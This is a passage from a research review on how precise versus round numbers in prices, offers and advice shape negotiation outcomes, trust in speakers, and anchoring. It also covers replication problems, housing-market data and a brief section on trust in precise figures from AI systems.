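| 2 | €980,000 | €602,000 | €641,000 |
| 3 | €979,000 | €632,000 | €690,000 |
| 4 | €978,800 | €661,000 | €717,000 |
| 5 | €978,790 | €691,000 | €724,000 |
| 6 | €978,782 | €720,000 | €709,000 |
| 7 | €978,781.70 | €750,000 | €673,000 |
| 8 | €978,781.63 | €779,000 | €616,000 |

The agents were therefore willing to pay most when the price was precise to about ten euros, and less for a price in cents than for a round one. The exact peak is uncertain, partly because this type of curve must be symmetrical around it. But a second experiment, with 225 amateurs and 207 goldsmiths and jewellers, had a similar result for a diamond necklace priced at around €180,000. Amateurs again offered more as the number of precise digits increased, and the curve for the professionals peaked at about 5.1 digits.

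In each of these experiments, the difference in shape between the amateurs' and professionals' curves narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067 and 0.083). The difference was significant when the researchers combined all five experiments (p < 0.001).

The third experiment tested whether the professionals just disliked prices with cents. In it, 150 estate agents imagined buying a chemical plant worth between €17 million and €25 million. On average, they would pay up to €19.64 million if the seller asked for €26,000,000, and €21.95 million if he asked for €25,750,000. If he asked for €25,748,637, the average fell to €19.85 million, even though the price had no cents.

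### Bargaining experience and knowledge of the goods

Estate agents know more than amateurs about both houses and bargaining, so these experiments could not show which kind of knowledge caused the backfire. The fourth experiment separated the two by recruiting 85 car mechanics and 94 car salespeople. Both groups knew cars, but the typical mechanic negotiated one sale a year, while the typical salesperson negotiated 125. Both groups read about a year-old Peugeot and said how much they would pay for it.

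| Seller's asking price | Mechanics would pay | Salespeople would pay |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37, with an explanation | €24,222 | €23,350 |

Without an explanation, the price in cents backfired only with the salespeople, so knowing about cars was not enough to make it backfire. Frech, Loschelder and Friese (2019), in *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, tested the opposite case, selling experience without knowledge of the product. In a preregistered experiment with 400 estate agents, some negotiated over a house and others over a motor yacht, which was outside their field. Too much precision backfired in both negotiations.

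The two experiments suggest that whether a precise offer backfires depends on negotiating experience, not on knowing what the item is worth. An estate agent may not know what a yacht should cost, but she has seen enough opening offers to find one quoted to the cent strange.

### Why an explanation removed the backfire

In the last row of the table, the seller explained that he had taken an expert's valuation of the car and adjusted it for inspections by licensed dealers, a small scratch and long-distance use. Salespeople who read this explanation were willing to pay about €2,400 more than those who saw an equally precise price without one. The amount was close to what salespeople would pay after seeing a moderately precise price.

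With the explanation, the buyer knows where the digits came from. Salespeople may otherwise take them as a sign of inexperience, but someone who starts with a valuation and corrects it several times will end up with a number that isn't round. Among participants who saw the most precise prices, the explanation raised the average rating of the seller's competence from 3.25 to 4.07 on a seven-point scale.

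The buyer learned that the seller had used a method, which is a reason to take his price more seriously. It is not a reason to trust the price to the cent, since nobody can say that exactly how much a small scratch lowers a car's value.

The explanation also mentioned an expert's valuation, which might make a buyer pay more whether the price was round or precise. The car experiment cannot rule this out, because no seller explained a round price. The fifth experiment, with 171 recruitment professionals, included explanations for round requests as well. A job candidate asked for a salary of about €48,000 and, in half the cases, explained that he had worked out an average for the job and adjusted it for his grade, qualifications and internships.

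| Candidate's request | Recruiters would pay, without explanation | Recruiters would pay, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| €48,000 | €41,700 | €42,407 |
| €47,850 or €48,150 | €43,393 | €42,600 |
| €47,842.87 or €48,157.13 | €42,016 | €43,325 |

With the explanation, the candidate with the most precise request did about €1,300 better and the one with the round request about €700 better, but the moderately precise candidate did about €800 worse. This suggests that the explanation mattered most where the digits needed explaining. The evidence is weaker than for the cars, because the gain for the most precise request narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063), as did the test of whether the explanation changed the effect of precision (p = 0.079).

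### What the results say about the two accounts

Scale granularity alone does not easily explain the backfire, since it predicts that the estate agents would stay closest to €978,781.63, and they moved furthest from it. The attribution-of-competence account predicts both the backfire and the benefit of a good explanation.

Loschelder and colleagues also tested whether either mechanism statistically explained the results. In the house experiment, the seller's apparent competence accounted for about €14,000 of the €29,500 that each digit added to an amateur's maximum price. Scale granularity, which they measured by counting the non-zero digits in the counteroffer, accounted for almost none of it. Competence also helped explain the effect in the other four experiments, while scale granularity did not. Frech and colleagues likewise found that the effect worked through how competent estate agents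 thought the other party was.

These tests may make the competence account look stronger than it is. The researchers measured competence by asking whether the seller knew the property's value, had researched it, had made a competent offer and had proposed a fair price. A buyer who is willing to pay more for a house will probably also call its price fair, whatever she thinks of the seller. The measure of scale granularity is also crude, because someone could think in steps of €50 and still round her final answer to the nearest thousand.

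Thorsteinson measured the fairness of an offer separately from the thought and effort behind it. In his first experiment, 292 people online imagined receiving a job offer with a salary of $40,000 or $39,982. Those offered $40,000 asked for $46,416 on average, while those offered $39,982 asked for $43,800. Others received the precise offer with a warning that companies sometimes use precise figures to discourage large counteroffers. If the precise figure worked by making the employer seem knowledgeable, the warning should have weakened its effect, but these people asked for an average of $43,372, slightly less than those who received the same offer without the warning.

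The apparent thought and effort behind the offer also didn't explain the smaller counteroffers in that experiment, and neither did the roundness of people's replies. Perceived fairness explained some of the effect in all three of Thorsteinson's experiments, although in the first only for people who had received the warning. The digits may therefore have changed what people thought of the salary more than what they thought of the employer. However, everyone in the first experiment had read that the offer came from an analysis of industry norms, so even the employer with the round figure seemed to have done some research, and the extra digits could add less to that impression.

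Scale granularity may explain how people make offers better than how they respond to them. In three experiments by Loschelder, Friese and Trötschel, apparent competence accounted for the effect of precise offers on recipients, while scale granularity accounted for why people making precise offers opened less ambitiously. A seller choosing her opening price has no one else's number to interpret. She presumably starts from what she thinks the item is worth and works upwards, so she may stop sooner if she thinks in tens of dollars instead of hundreds.

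## Experiments on trust in speakers and advisers who give precise figures

Experiments without bargaining rule out some explanations of the precision effect. For example, when participants judge how sure a stranger is of an answer such as "2,611 miles", the stranger isn't selling anything and the participants have no number to adjust.

### Choosing an adviser by the digits

In 2014, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published two experiments on trust in people who give precise figures. In one, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013), 187 undergraduates read ten questions with numerical answers and estimated how confident the person behind each answer was. Some answers were precise, such as "2,611 miles", and others were round, such as "2,600 miles". The students thought people who gave more significant figures were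 more confident.

The questions were about geography. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* gives another pair of answers, 20.85 miles and 21 miles, neither of which is a round number. If the students responded to such pairs as they did to the others, they were sensitive to how many digits a person gave, not only to whether the number was round.

A reader may think that someone who gives a distance to the hundredth of a mile is confident but wrong. The other experiment came closer to measuring trust. Its 163 paid participants played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, guessing what items cost after hearing suggestions from an audience. One audience member might suggest $60 and another $63. Participants then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, and they preferred those who had given precise figures.

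This shows that the precision of a figure can affect whose advice people choose, but not that the effect is large. If two advisers differ only in how precise their figures are, a very slight preference is enough to settle the choice. That preference might disappear if people also knew the advisers' jobs or how accurate their earlier guesses had been. Shop prices are also often not round, so a guess of $63 may have suggested that the adviser knew how shops set prices.

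Oppenheimer warned advisers that precision carries a risk. He told InvestmentNews that some research in legal psychology suggests people become more sceptical of a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong, and "it's easier to be wrong, the more specific you are". Nobody had tested this with investment advice.

### How far people follow precise advice

Choosing an adviser is one thing, and changing your mind because of what he says is another. To measure the second, psychologists ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and let them revise their own. They then calculate the weight of advice:

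(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 300 miles apart, an adviser says 400, and she settles on 340. She has moved 40 of the 100 miles towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 346 results from 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They tested which characteristics of the participants, tasks and advisers predicted how much weight people gave to advice. The only independent predictor was information suggesting that the advice was good. People might therefore give more weight to a figure with extra digits if they take the digits as a sign of good advice.

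In *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, Schultze and Loschelder (2021) used a preregistered experiment with 195 people to test two competing predictions from research on bargaining. People might rely more on advice the more precise it was, as amateurs did with house prices, or less once it became too precise, as estate agents did. The results favoured the first prediction. Reliance increased with precision and never fell, although some increases in precision made no difference.

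Too much precision may have backfired in bargaining but not here for two reasons. A seller gains from a high price and might invent digits to defend it, while an adviser in an experiment has no stake in the answer. Also, in the car experiment, too much precision backfired only with professional negotiators who had seen many opening offers, and few people have that much experience with numerical advice from strangers.

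Participants who thought the advice was better also relied on it more, and perceived quality statistically accounted for the effect of precision. Schultze and Loschelder note that this does not prove that perceived quality caused the reliance, but they argue that it rules out a pure demand effect, in which participants do what they think the experimenter wants. However, a participant who guessed that the experiment was about precision might have both rated precise advice higher and given it more weight, so a demand effect could still explain the result.

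People also tend to follow the combined advice of several advisers more than the advice of one. Bengelsdorf, Treffenstädt and Schulz-Hardt, in *Why Do We Follow Multiple Advisors' Advice More Than One Advisor's?*, propose that precision may be part of the reason. Averages are rarely round, even when every adviser gives a round number. If three advisers say 40, 50 and 50, the average is 46.7. The last digit comes from the division rather than from anything the advisers know, so it is no reason to trust the average more, though there are other good reasons to trust an average over a single guess.

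### Doubtful sources and irrelevant digits

If people treat precision as a sign of knowledge, it should no longer influence them when they doubt that the speaker knows the subject. Zhang and Schwarz tested this with two versions of their story about a new car, which was either promised by a chief research officer or rumoured on a fan website. The 128 participants rated the chance of an on-time launch on a scale from 1 to 7 and estimated how long any delay would last.

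| Source | Wording | Chance of launch on time (1–7) | Expected delay, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief research officer | 104 weeks | 4.0 | 9.6 months |
| Chief research officer | 2 years | 3.3 | 17.6 months |
| Fan website | 104 weeks | 2.8 | 13.8 months |
| Fan website | 2 years | 3.4 | 17.4 months |

The pattern fits the theory, but with about 32 people in each group the statistical evidence is not strong. For the chance of an on-time launch, the effect of wording differed significantly between the two sources, but the effect for the research officer alone fell short of significance (p < 0.1). For the delay, the officer's wording had a clear effect, but the difference in effect between the sources narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08).

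Zhang and Schwarz also warn companies that giving a more precise figure than they could plausibly know will damage their credibility. People did think the launch less likely to be on time when the fan website's rumour was worded as "104 weeks". But the difference could easily be chance, and the expected delays showed the opposite pattern, so the warning rests more on their theory than on this experiment.

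Another experiment varied the speaker's honesty. Sixty-five people imagined a power cut that the electricity company promised to fix within "4 days" or "96 hours". Some read that the company had been on a list of the most trustworthy companies for 11 years, while others read that it had repeatedly falsified its financial records. They then estimated the chance that the power would return early, within three days, and the chance that it would return on the fourth day.

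| Promise from the trusted company | Back within three days | Back on the fourth day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "96 hours" | 17% | 49% | 66% |
| "4 days" | 43% | 26% | 69% |

The totals are almost the same, so people were no more likely to believe that the trusted company would meet its deadline when it said "96 hours". They did expect it to finish closer to the deadline, so the finer unit narrowed what they thought the company was promising. With the dishonest company, the wording made no reliable difference to when people expected the power to return. Each group had only about 16 people, though, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

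The same narrowing can change which product people choose. Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to choose a GPS device to rent for a difficult 90-minute hike. One cost $15 and had a battery life of up to 2 hours, and the other cost $25 and lasted up to 3 hours. When the description gave these times in hours, 26 percent chose the cheaper device. When it gave them in minutes, 57 percent did.

Estimates from 36 other people suggest why. They expected "up to 2 hours" to mean 89 minutes in practice, which is just too short for the hike, and "up to 120 minutes" to mean 106. This experiment alone can't rule out that a larger number also feels like more battery, but that would not explain the results for the car, where the larger number led people to expect a shorter delay.

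Precision should also lose its effect when the digits have no bearing on the question. The basketball experiment by Zhang and Schwarz, with 95 people, is consistent with this. Guesses about the player in eighth place averaged 41.0 percent when the figure for the fifth player was 50 percent, and 47.3 percent when it was 50.2 percent. For the player in 108th place, the averages were 32.0 and 27.9 percent, so guesses were lower after the more precise figure, but this difference could be due to chance.

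A follow-up with 70 students suggests that people guessing about the 108th player had not ignored the figure for the fifth player. Students who saw no figure guessed that the 108th player made 42 percent of his shots, while those who saw one guessed about 33 percent, whether it was round or precise. The figure thus moved guesses further from 50 percent, whereas an anchor normally pulls guesses closer. The students had probably reasoned that if the fifth-best player makes only half his shots, someone 103 places lower must make far fewer. The difference between the round and precise figures, a fifth of a percentage point, does not affect that reasoning.

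### Competent but fussy

Precise numbers can make a speaker seem more capable but less likeable. Beltrama and colleagues found this in their cartoon experiment and in an earlier one with written scenes. In the earlier experiment, 155 Americans (after exclusions) each read six scenes in which someone gave precise numbers, plain round numbers, or round numbers with "about" or "around". On seven-point scales, precise speakers scored 0.17 points higher for competence than those who said "about" or "around", but 0.21 points lower for warmth and 0.27 points higher for fussiness. In the cartoon experiment, too, the drop in warmth and the rise in fussiness were each larger than the gain in competence.

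Each scene came in four versions. The speaker was testifying in court, trying to persuade someone, chatting with a stranger or getting to know new colleagues. The researchers expected precision to help most in court, where details matter and the witness's credibility is at stake, and least among colleagues. These are the comparisons in which the setting made a significant difference:

| Experiment | Rating | Wordings compared | One setting | Other setting |
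|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenes | Competence | Precise / "about" | Court: 5.13 / 4.74 | New colleagues: 4.93 / 4.95 |
| Written scenes | Fussiness | Plain round / "about" | Court: 4.20 / 4.21 | New colleagues: 4.37 / 3.98 |
| Cartoons | Competence | Precise / plain round | Persuasion: 5.23 / 4.98 | Court: 4.90 / 4.84 |
| Cartoons | Warmth | Precise / plain round | Stranger: 4.34 / 4.78 | Court: 3.88 / 3.89 |

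None of the four differences appeared in both experiments, though each makes sense on its own. For example, saying "about fifty minutes" makes a witness sound unsure of her evidence, but not a colleague at lunch. The contrast between court and colleagues disappeared in the experiment with cartoons, even though the cartoons were supposed to make the settings more vivid.

Some or all of these differences may be due to chance. Three wordings form three pairs and four settings form six, so there are 18 possible comparisons for each of the three ratings, or 54 in each experiment. If the setting had no effect, about one comparison in 20 would still look significant, or two or three per experiment, and each experiment produced two. The results mostly fit the researchers' predictions, which is some reason to believe them, but the evidence that precise speakers seem less warm and more fussy is much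 stronger than the evidence about which settings produce this effect.

Beltrama and colleagues also ask whether precision makes a speaker seem more competent or saying "about" makes her seem less so. Speakers who said "forty-nine" and those who said a plain "fifty" seemed almost equally competent. If "fifty" is neutral, this means that precision adds nothing to apparent competence and "about" reduces it. But listeners can also take "fifty" as exact, in which case it may also make the speaker seem somewhat more competent. The researchers suggest adding a speaker whose number is blurred out as a neutral comparison.

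In the experiments' scenes, the speaker could plausibly have known the exact figure. A commuter can look up how long his train takes, so saying "forty-nine minutes" mainly shows that he bothered to give the detail. But when a forecaster says 37 percent, her audience may wonder whether anyone could know the answer that precisely.

A smaller study, *The Effect of Precision and Context on Social Perception*, found less benefit. Its 97 participants read short dialogues, such as one in which a driver asks a passer-by for the nearest petrol station and is told it is either 4 miles or 4.14 miles down the road. They rated precise speakers as more articulate (an estimated effect of 0.27 on the rating scale) and more intelligent (0.30), but also as more pedantic (0.34) and more pretentious (0.52).

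The estimated effect for "confident" and "knowledgeable", the two traits closest to the precision effect, was only 0.13 and could be chance (p = 0.16). This seems at odds with the students who thought precise answers to geography questions showed confidence. However, the study is too small to exclude an effect on confidence as large as the one on intelligence. The setting may also matter, since a passer-by would not normally know a distance to hundredths of a mile. People may find such a speaker clever and pretentious without concluding that he knows the road.

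The setting again had little influence. Where it had an effect, precision raised a speaker's apparent knowledge more when the driver only wanted a restaurant than when he was running out of fuel. Beltrama and colleagues had expected the opposite, because details matter more when fuel is low.

### Figures from computers and chatbots

According to conversational theory, digits are informative because a speaker chose them. Zhang and Schwarz tested this in an experiment in which 112 people online saw the retail price of a DVD drive and guessed what retailers paid for it. Half read that a major retailer charged $29.75 or $30. The rest picked three retailers from a list of five and waited a few seconds while a program appeared to calculate their average price, which also came to $29.75 or $30.

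| Source of the price | Estimated cost below $29.75 | Estimated cost below $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $4.70 | $8.20 |
| Computer program | $8.10 | $7.60 |

When the price came from the retailer, people who saw $29.75 guessed a cost much closer to it (*d* = 0.82), but when it came from the program, they guessed a cost slightly farther from it (*d* = 0.1).

Each group had only about 28 people, so these figures are rough. Precision reduced the adjustment by $3.50 for the retailer and increased it by $0.50 for the program. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $0.30 to $7.70 for the $4.00 difference between these effects. They are also compatible with a true reduction of about $2 for the program, more than half of the effect for the retailer. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the source mattered, but weak evidence that precise figures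 from a computer have no effect.

The two sources differed in more than whether they were human. A retailer sets its own price, so a shop that charges $29.75 may seem to have trimmed its profit. That would put its cost close to the price, whatever people think of the shop's knowledge. The computer gave an average, which no seller had set. Averages are also seldom round, so $29.75 is unremarkable and $30 looks just as exact. To find out whether the computer itself made the difference, the researchers would have needed a person who averaged the same three prices.

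Later research on AI found an effect of precision where Zhang and Schwarz did not. In *When do you trust AI?*, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) ran five studies of how consumers respond to information and recommendations from an AI. People judged the information more favourably, and were more willing to act on it, when it came in precise figures. In three of the studies, consumers' trust statistically accounted for the effect. The effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and on the quality of the products it recommended.

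The two sets of results may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues measured opinions of the information, while Zhang and Schwarz measured how far people adjusted from a price. But given the newer studies, it is hard to argue that precision has no influence without a human speaker. The 2013 result is easier to defend as a finding about calculated averages.

Precise figures from a machine might earn trust for at least two reasons. People may treat an AI as a speaker that chooses its words, in which case Grice's reasoning applies to it much as it does to a person. Or they may treat it as an instrument. A kitchen scale that reads 251 grams seems better than one that reads 250, because the display normally reflects how finely the scale can measure. People can infer this without assuming that the scale is being cooperative. Either inference can be wrong, since a cheap scale can show more digits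 than its sensor supports and a program can print a guess to six decimal places.

Microsoft advises designers of AI products to match the precision of the numbers on screen to the system's performance, with finer figures to show that it performs well and ranges, rounded numbers or words such as "about" to show that it may make mistakes. This advice assumes that users take precision as a sign of good performance. If designers follow it, the digits are informative, because a person chose them with the user in mind. If they don't, users who have learned to trust precise figures will be worse off.

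Studies of wording suggest that people respond to chatbots partly as they would to human speakers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reviews experiments in which users were more likely to check an answer when the AI added a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Expressing doubt in the first person also made users less likely to accept incorrect suggestions. These experiments tested hedges rather than numbers, but a round number can also signal uncertainty.

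Too much confidence can also reduce trust. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot?* describes an experiment in which 24 people used a chatbot that answered either confidently or with signs of doubt. The confident chatbot seemed more competent to participants, and they more often chose it as their main source. But some lost trust when it sounded too confident, especially if it could not support its claims. With so few participants, the experiment is little more than an illustration, though the result resembles the car salespeople's reaction to a price in cents that came without an explanation.

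Precise prices from a machine may also make customers suspect price discrimination, meaning that the company charges different customers different amounts for the same thing. This suspicion is separate from doubts about competence. Customers may think a shopkeeper who asks for $187.43 has worked out his costs, but suspect that a program used to set the same price has calculated what they in particular will pay. *When Precision Backfires*, a study of tourists published in 2026, examines whether exact prices from an AI recommendation agent raise this suspicion, and how the reaction depends on people's general trust in the competence of AI.

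Most of these experiments test a single encounter, whereas many people now ask the same chatbot questions every day and can check some of its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that people sometimes trust computers too little and sometimes too much, and that they rely more on a system when they have seen or read that it is highly accurate. Seeing how accurate a chatbot is might teach users to discount its extra digits. But a long conversation also gives the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them, and researchers do not yet know how people adjust their trust over many natural conversations.

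## Replications, pooled analyses and market data

Loschelder and colleagues counted 49 studies of precise anchors, and all of them found the precision effect. Even if the effect is real, a few of the studies should probably have missed it by chance.

### Why an all-positive record is suspect

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and psychologists often aim for 80 percent. If the precision effect is real and all 49 studies had that much power, the chance that every one would reach statistical significance is about 1 in 56,000 (0.8⁴⁹). With 95 percent power, the chance is 8 percent. The record is less surprising if some studies were counted as successes just because the precise anchor did better than the round one, even if the difference wasn't significant. A study with 80 percent power gets the direction right about 99.7 percent of the time, so 49 results in the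 right direction would be unremarkable.

Selective publication could explain the lack of published failures. Journals prefer positive results, and researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished or try several analyses until one gives a positive result. The effect may still be real, but the published studies will exaggerate its size, because a small study usually reaches significance only when chance has inflated the result.

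The first experiments on the rounded price effect, a separate finding about round numbers, also all succeeded. In 2015, Wadhwa and Zhang reported five experiments in which people were keener to buy at a round price when relying on their feelings, and at a non-round price when reasoning. *Does it actually feel right?* (Harms, Genau and colleagues, 2018) checked these results with a p-curve, a test of whether significant p-values bunch near zero, as they should if an effect is real, or spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, as they should if there is none. Eight of Wadhwa and Zhang's 14 significant results were below 0.025, where seven would be expected if there were no effect. With so few results, the test was inconclusive. However, 82 percent of the main tests had succeeded, more than expected from their estimated power, which was typically 59 percent.

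Harms and colleagues then repeated the fifth experiment with 588 German speakers, almost twice the original number. Participants either described their feelings about words such as "baby" and "family" or did arithmetic, and then said how likely they were to buy digital binoculars priced at €80.00 or €81.43. The predicted pattern did not appear for the binoculars (p = 0.44) or for an instant camera at the same prices (p = 0.11). People who had described their feelings did like the instant camera more at the round price (p = 0.02), so there may be a small effect. The team learned only after finishing its replication that the original experiment had also shown pictures with the words.

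*Psychological price perception may exert a weaker effect on purchasing decisions* describes another preregistered test, in which 266 people made 4,788 decisions about buying lottery tickets. They were not reliably more likely to buy at a round price such as 2.00, or at a price just below it such as 1.99, than at 2.01. Both tests concern how attractive a product seems at a given price, so they do not show whether precise numbers make stronger anchors.

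### Repeating the original experiment

Janiszewski and Uy's evidence for the precision effect is stronger than Wadhwa and Zhang's evidence for theirs. The main result in each of their first three experiments had a p-value below 0.001, which is hard to achieve through selective reporting alone. Replication Index raises more doubts about the two experiments that tested whether the gap between precise and round prices widens when people have more reason to adjust. The second had many more participants than the first, but its result was only just significant. Optional stopping, in which researchers keep adding participants until the result becomes significant, could produce this pattern, but the numbers are not proof of it.

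The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals and found effects that were on average half as large as the originals. One of those studies was the first of Janiszewski and Uy's two experiments on the widening gap. With 120 participants instead of the original 59, the replication again found that people adjusted less from precise prices than from round ones (p = 0.014), but the gap did not widen.

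The project's data, available on R-universe, give a correlation of 0.33 for the original and 0.23 for the replication, but these figures measure different effects. As Replication Index points out, the first is for the widening of the gap between precise and round prices and the second is for the gap itself, so the project recorded a success by mistake. The published statistics imply a gap of about 2.2 standard deviations in the original and 0.46 in the replication. The precision effect was therefore still present, but at about a fifth of its original size, a much steeper decline than the correlations suggest.

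### Anchoring in general and precision in particular

The evidence for anchoring itself is much stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results, of which 1,280 compare people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one. On average, the two groups' estimates differed by 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.765 to 0.884. The difference remained large after corrections for publication bias.

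Claims about what makes anchoring stronger or weaker have a worse record than anchoring itself. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) collected data on 21,359 people from 96 studies and found similar anchoring effects in published and unpublished studies. But it also cites failed replications that cast doubt on several supposed influences on anchoring, including intelligence, self-control and personality. Precision is another supposed influence, so strong evidence for anchoring does little to show that precision affects it.

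Pooling old studies is also a poor way to test such influences, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others. In the meta-analysis, for example, studies that offered incentives tended to find weaker anchoring, but the incentives may not have been the cause. A metastudy avoids this problem by randomly varying many features of an experiment within one large study. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered metastudy with 1,968 participants. Anchoring was stronger when the anchors were more extreme or people had other things to keep in mind. It was weaker when the anchor was less informative or people received help in avoiding the bias. Incentives and precision had small or null effects.

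An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, explains that the metastudy compared high anchors with low ones. If precise anchors are stronger, they should pull the two groups' estimates further apart than round ones do. That effect is harder to detect than a simple difference between two groups. If each participant made one estimate, and equal numbers saw each combination of high or low and precise or round anchors, the margin of error would be about 0.18 standard deviations, over a fifth of the usual anchoring effect. A modest precision effect could therefore go unnoticed. The margin would be smaller if each person made several estimates.

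Even so, the result fits poorly with the scale-granularity account, which predicts smaller adjustments from any precise number, whoever supplies it. The attribution-of-competence account would predict little effect in the metastudy, because the anchors came from the experimenters and participants had little reason to treat the digits as a sign of anyone's knowledge. The metastudy measured people's estimates, not whether a precise figure makes a speaker seem more confident or better informed.

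Precision did matter in two preregistered studies in which the number came from another person. These were Schultze and Loschelder's experiment on advice and a test of estate agents, *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*. The latter found that precise prices were stronger anchors up to a point. Selective publication cannot explain that finding, because the study was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results. However, Loschelder is an author of both studies, so a test by researchers with no stake in the theory would strengthen the evidence considerably.

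### Precise offers that people refuse to discuss

Most bargaining experiments begin with two people who have already agreed to negotiate, but in a market a buyer can see the price and walk away. One of the researchers behind *Too precise to pursue* once advised a colleague to ask a precise price for his flat, and the colleague chose something like $454,963. Nobody made an offer, although the price was reasonable for the market.

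Lee, Loschelder and colleagues (2018), in *Too precise to pursue*, tested whether the digits could have been the cause. They asked 201 business students to imagine hiring a venue when they had time to negotiate with only one of two coordinators. One asked for $22,000 and the other for $21,947. Only 18 percent chose the coordinator with the lower, precise price. On average, the students thought she would go no lower than $20,470 and the other coordinator would go down to $19,110.

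The round price was always on the left of the screen, which may have helped it. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the order and had 440 students choose between a round price, such as $350,000 for a flat, and a slightly lower one with more digits.

| Significant figures in the lower price | Example | Chose to negotiate with that seller |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $349,000 | 53.1% |
| 4 | $348,900 | 46.9% |
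| 5 | $348,890 | 37.0% |
| 6 | $348,889 | 36.3% |

The lower price was slightly more popular than the round one when it had only one extra digit. A seller therefore seems to lose little by asking for $349,000, and the drawback comes with extra digits that few sellers would use.

In three more experiments, participants played landlords and received a single rent offer. The precise offers were slightly higher than the round ones, so the landlords had a financial reason to prefer them.

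| Participants | Round offer | Precise offer | Refused to deal after round offer | Refused to deal after precise offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 online | $1,100 or $600 | $1,115 or $615 | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| 554 business students | $2,100 | $2,117.53 | 43.8% | 60.0% |
| 155 online | $2,100 | $2,117.53 | 29.3% | 47.5% |

The difference narrowly missed significance in the smallest experiment (p = 0.054) but was clear in the other two. In the last experiment, participants also rated the renter, and they saw him as more inflexible when his offer was precise. This impression statistically accounted for their refusals, while how knowledgeable he seemed did not.

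"Inflexible" may be too narrow a description of what these participants disliked. The scale also included whether the renter seemed neurotic or unreasonable, which is close to how precise speakers came across in Beltrama and colleagues' cartoons, as pedantic and uptight. To test inflexibility directly, Lee and colleagues gave 107 people reviews of a renter by earlier landlords. When the reviews called him inflexible, 81 percent refused to negotiate, compared with 7 percent when they called him flexible. This shows that people avoid stubborn negotiators, but a review calling someone stubborn is a much stronger hint of stubbornness than a rent offer that ends in 53 cents.

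The findings are compatible with earlier ones in which precise offers earned better counteroffers, because an offer can put some people off and still be a strong anchor for those who keep negotiating. Among the business students, 56 percent were willing to deal after the round offer and 40 percent after the precise one, so precision reduced the number of willing landlords by more than a quarter. This matters more to a renter who wants a particular flat than to one with many to choose from. A forecaster who says 37 percent might also seem unwilling to reconsider, although these experiments involved only bargaining.

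### House sales and online bargaining

Janiszewski and Uy found that Florida homes with precise asking prices sold for closer to those prices. The link was statistically clear, but the published statistics imply that precision explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in sale prices that remained after accounting for the asking price.

Lee and colleagues point out that this study and a 2010 study of house prices by Thomas, Simon and Kadiyali both used completed sales, which leave out homes that didn't sell. They instead studied 11,203 properties on sale in six American cities on 18 April 2015, and recorded whether each seller had already cut the price. About 34 percent had.

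They measured precision as the share of digits left after removing the zeros at the end, which is 2/6 for $430,000 and 4/6 for $420,300. Sellers with more precise prices were more likely to have cut them, even after the researchers accounted for the asking price, time on the market, location, size and age of the property. The coefficients from the simplest version of the analysis imply a 32 percent chance of a cut for a home listed at $430,000 and a 36 percent chance for one listed at $420,300. Precision did not predict the size of the cut.

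A list of homes still on sale leaves out those that sold quickly. If precise prices attract a fast sale in some cases and no offers in others, the list would mainly show the homes that got no offers. The measure also treats $399,900 and $420,300 as equally precise, although sellers often choose prices like $399,900 just to stay below a round number.

Whether precision helps a seller also depends on whether buyers bid below or above the asking price. *Precision in a Seller's Market* reports that round asking prices led to higher counteroffers and higher selling prices. The precision effect, which keeps counteroffers closer to precise prices, can explain the apparent contradiction with the Florida data. In a slow market, buyers bid below the asking price, so a seller gains from a precise price that keeps their bids close to it. When many buyers compete for each home, they bid above the asking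 price, and a round price helps the seller by letting bids rise further. Precise offers also led the car sellers in Mason and colleagues' experiment to ask for smaller increases.

### What sellers' choices can hide

All these sellers chose how precise to make their prices, and those who chose precise ones may have known more about what their homes were worth. Researchers can adjust for the size and age of a house, but they rarely know how well informed its owner was or how soon the owner had to move.

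The owner's hurry is a particular problem because it seems to affect the numbers that sellers choose. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Backus, Blake and Tadelis found that sellers bargaining on eBay use round prices to signal that they will accept less in order to sell faster. Economists call such a signal cheap talk because any seller can send it freely. It can still be informative if sellers want different things. A seller who needs the money this week is happy to attract more bidders at lower prices, while one who can wait would lose by pretending to be in a hurry. Buyers can then use a round price to judge the seller's patience, but not her knowledge.

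The Florida result might therefore appear even if digits had no effect on buyers. Sellers in a hurry would choose round prices and accept lower bids, so their homes would sell for less relative to the asking price. This explanation fits the price cuts in Lee and colleagues' data less well. If sellers with precise prices were more patient, they should have cut their prices less often, but they cut them more often. Buyers may have stayed away, as the experiments suggest, or these sellers may have asked too much at the start.

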